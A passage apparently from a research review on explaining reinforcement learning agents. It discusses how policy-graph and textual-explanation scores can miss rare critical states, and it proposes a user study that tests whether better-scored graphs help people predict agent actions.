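None of these studies compares uniform, visitation-weighted, stakes-based and goal-based scores on the same agents. The Overcooked tests come closest. Adding the uniform average to them would require no new runs, because each policy graph already contains the probabilities for every node. A stakes-based score would require new runs to estimate the action values.

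*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) turns written explanations of an agent into rules, then checks how well the rules match the agent's logged actions and how well they perform in its place. The method filters out infrequent conditions before writing the explanation. In a situation that no remaining condition covers, the rules use the action for the nearest one. A rare critical state could therefore be missing from the explanation before anyone computes a score.

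None of these studies tests whether a graph with a better score helps people predict what an agent will do in a rare critical state. Montese and colleagues plan a user study of trust among non-experts. In the CAPS study, people did predict actions, but only at three hand-picked moments in Mountain Car. Researchers could test this more directly by using different scores to choose several graphs of one agent, showing each graph to a separate group of people, and asking them what the agent will do in states where a mistake would have serious consequences. They could then start the agent in those states and count how many predictions were right.
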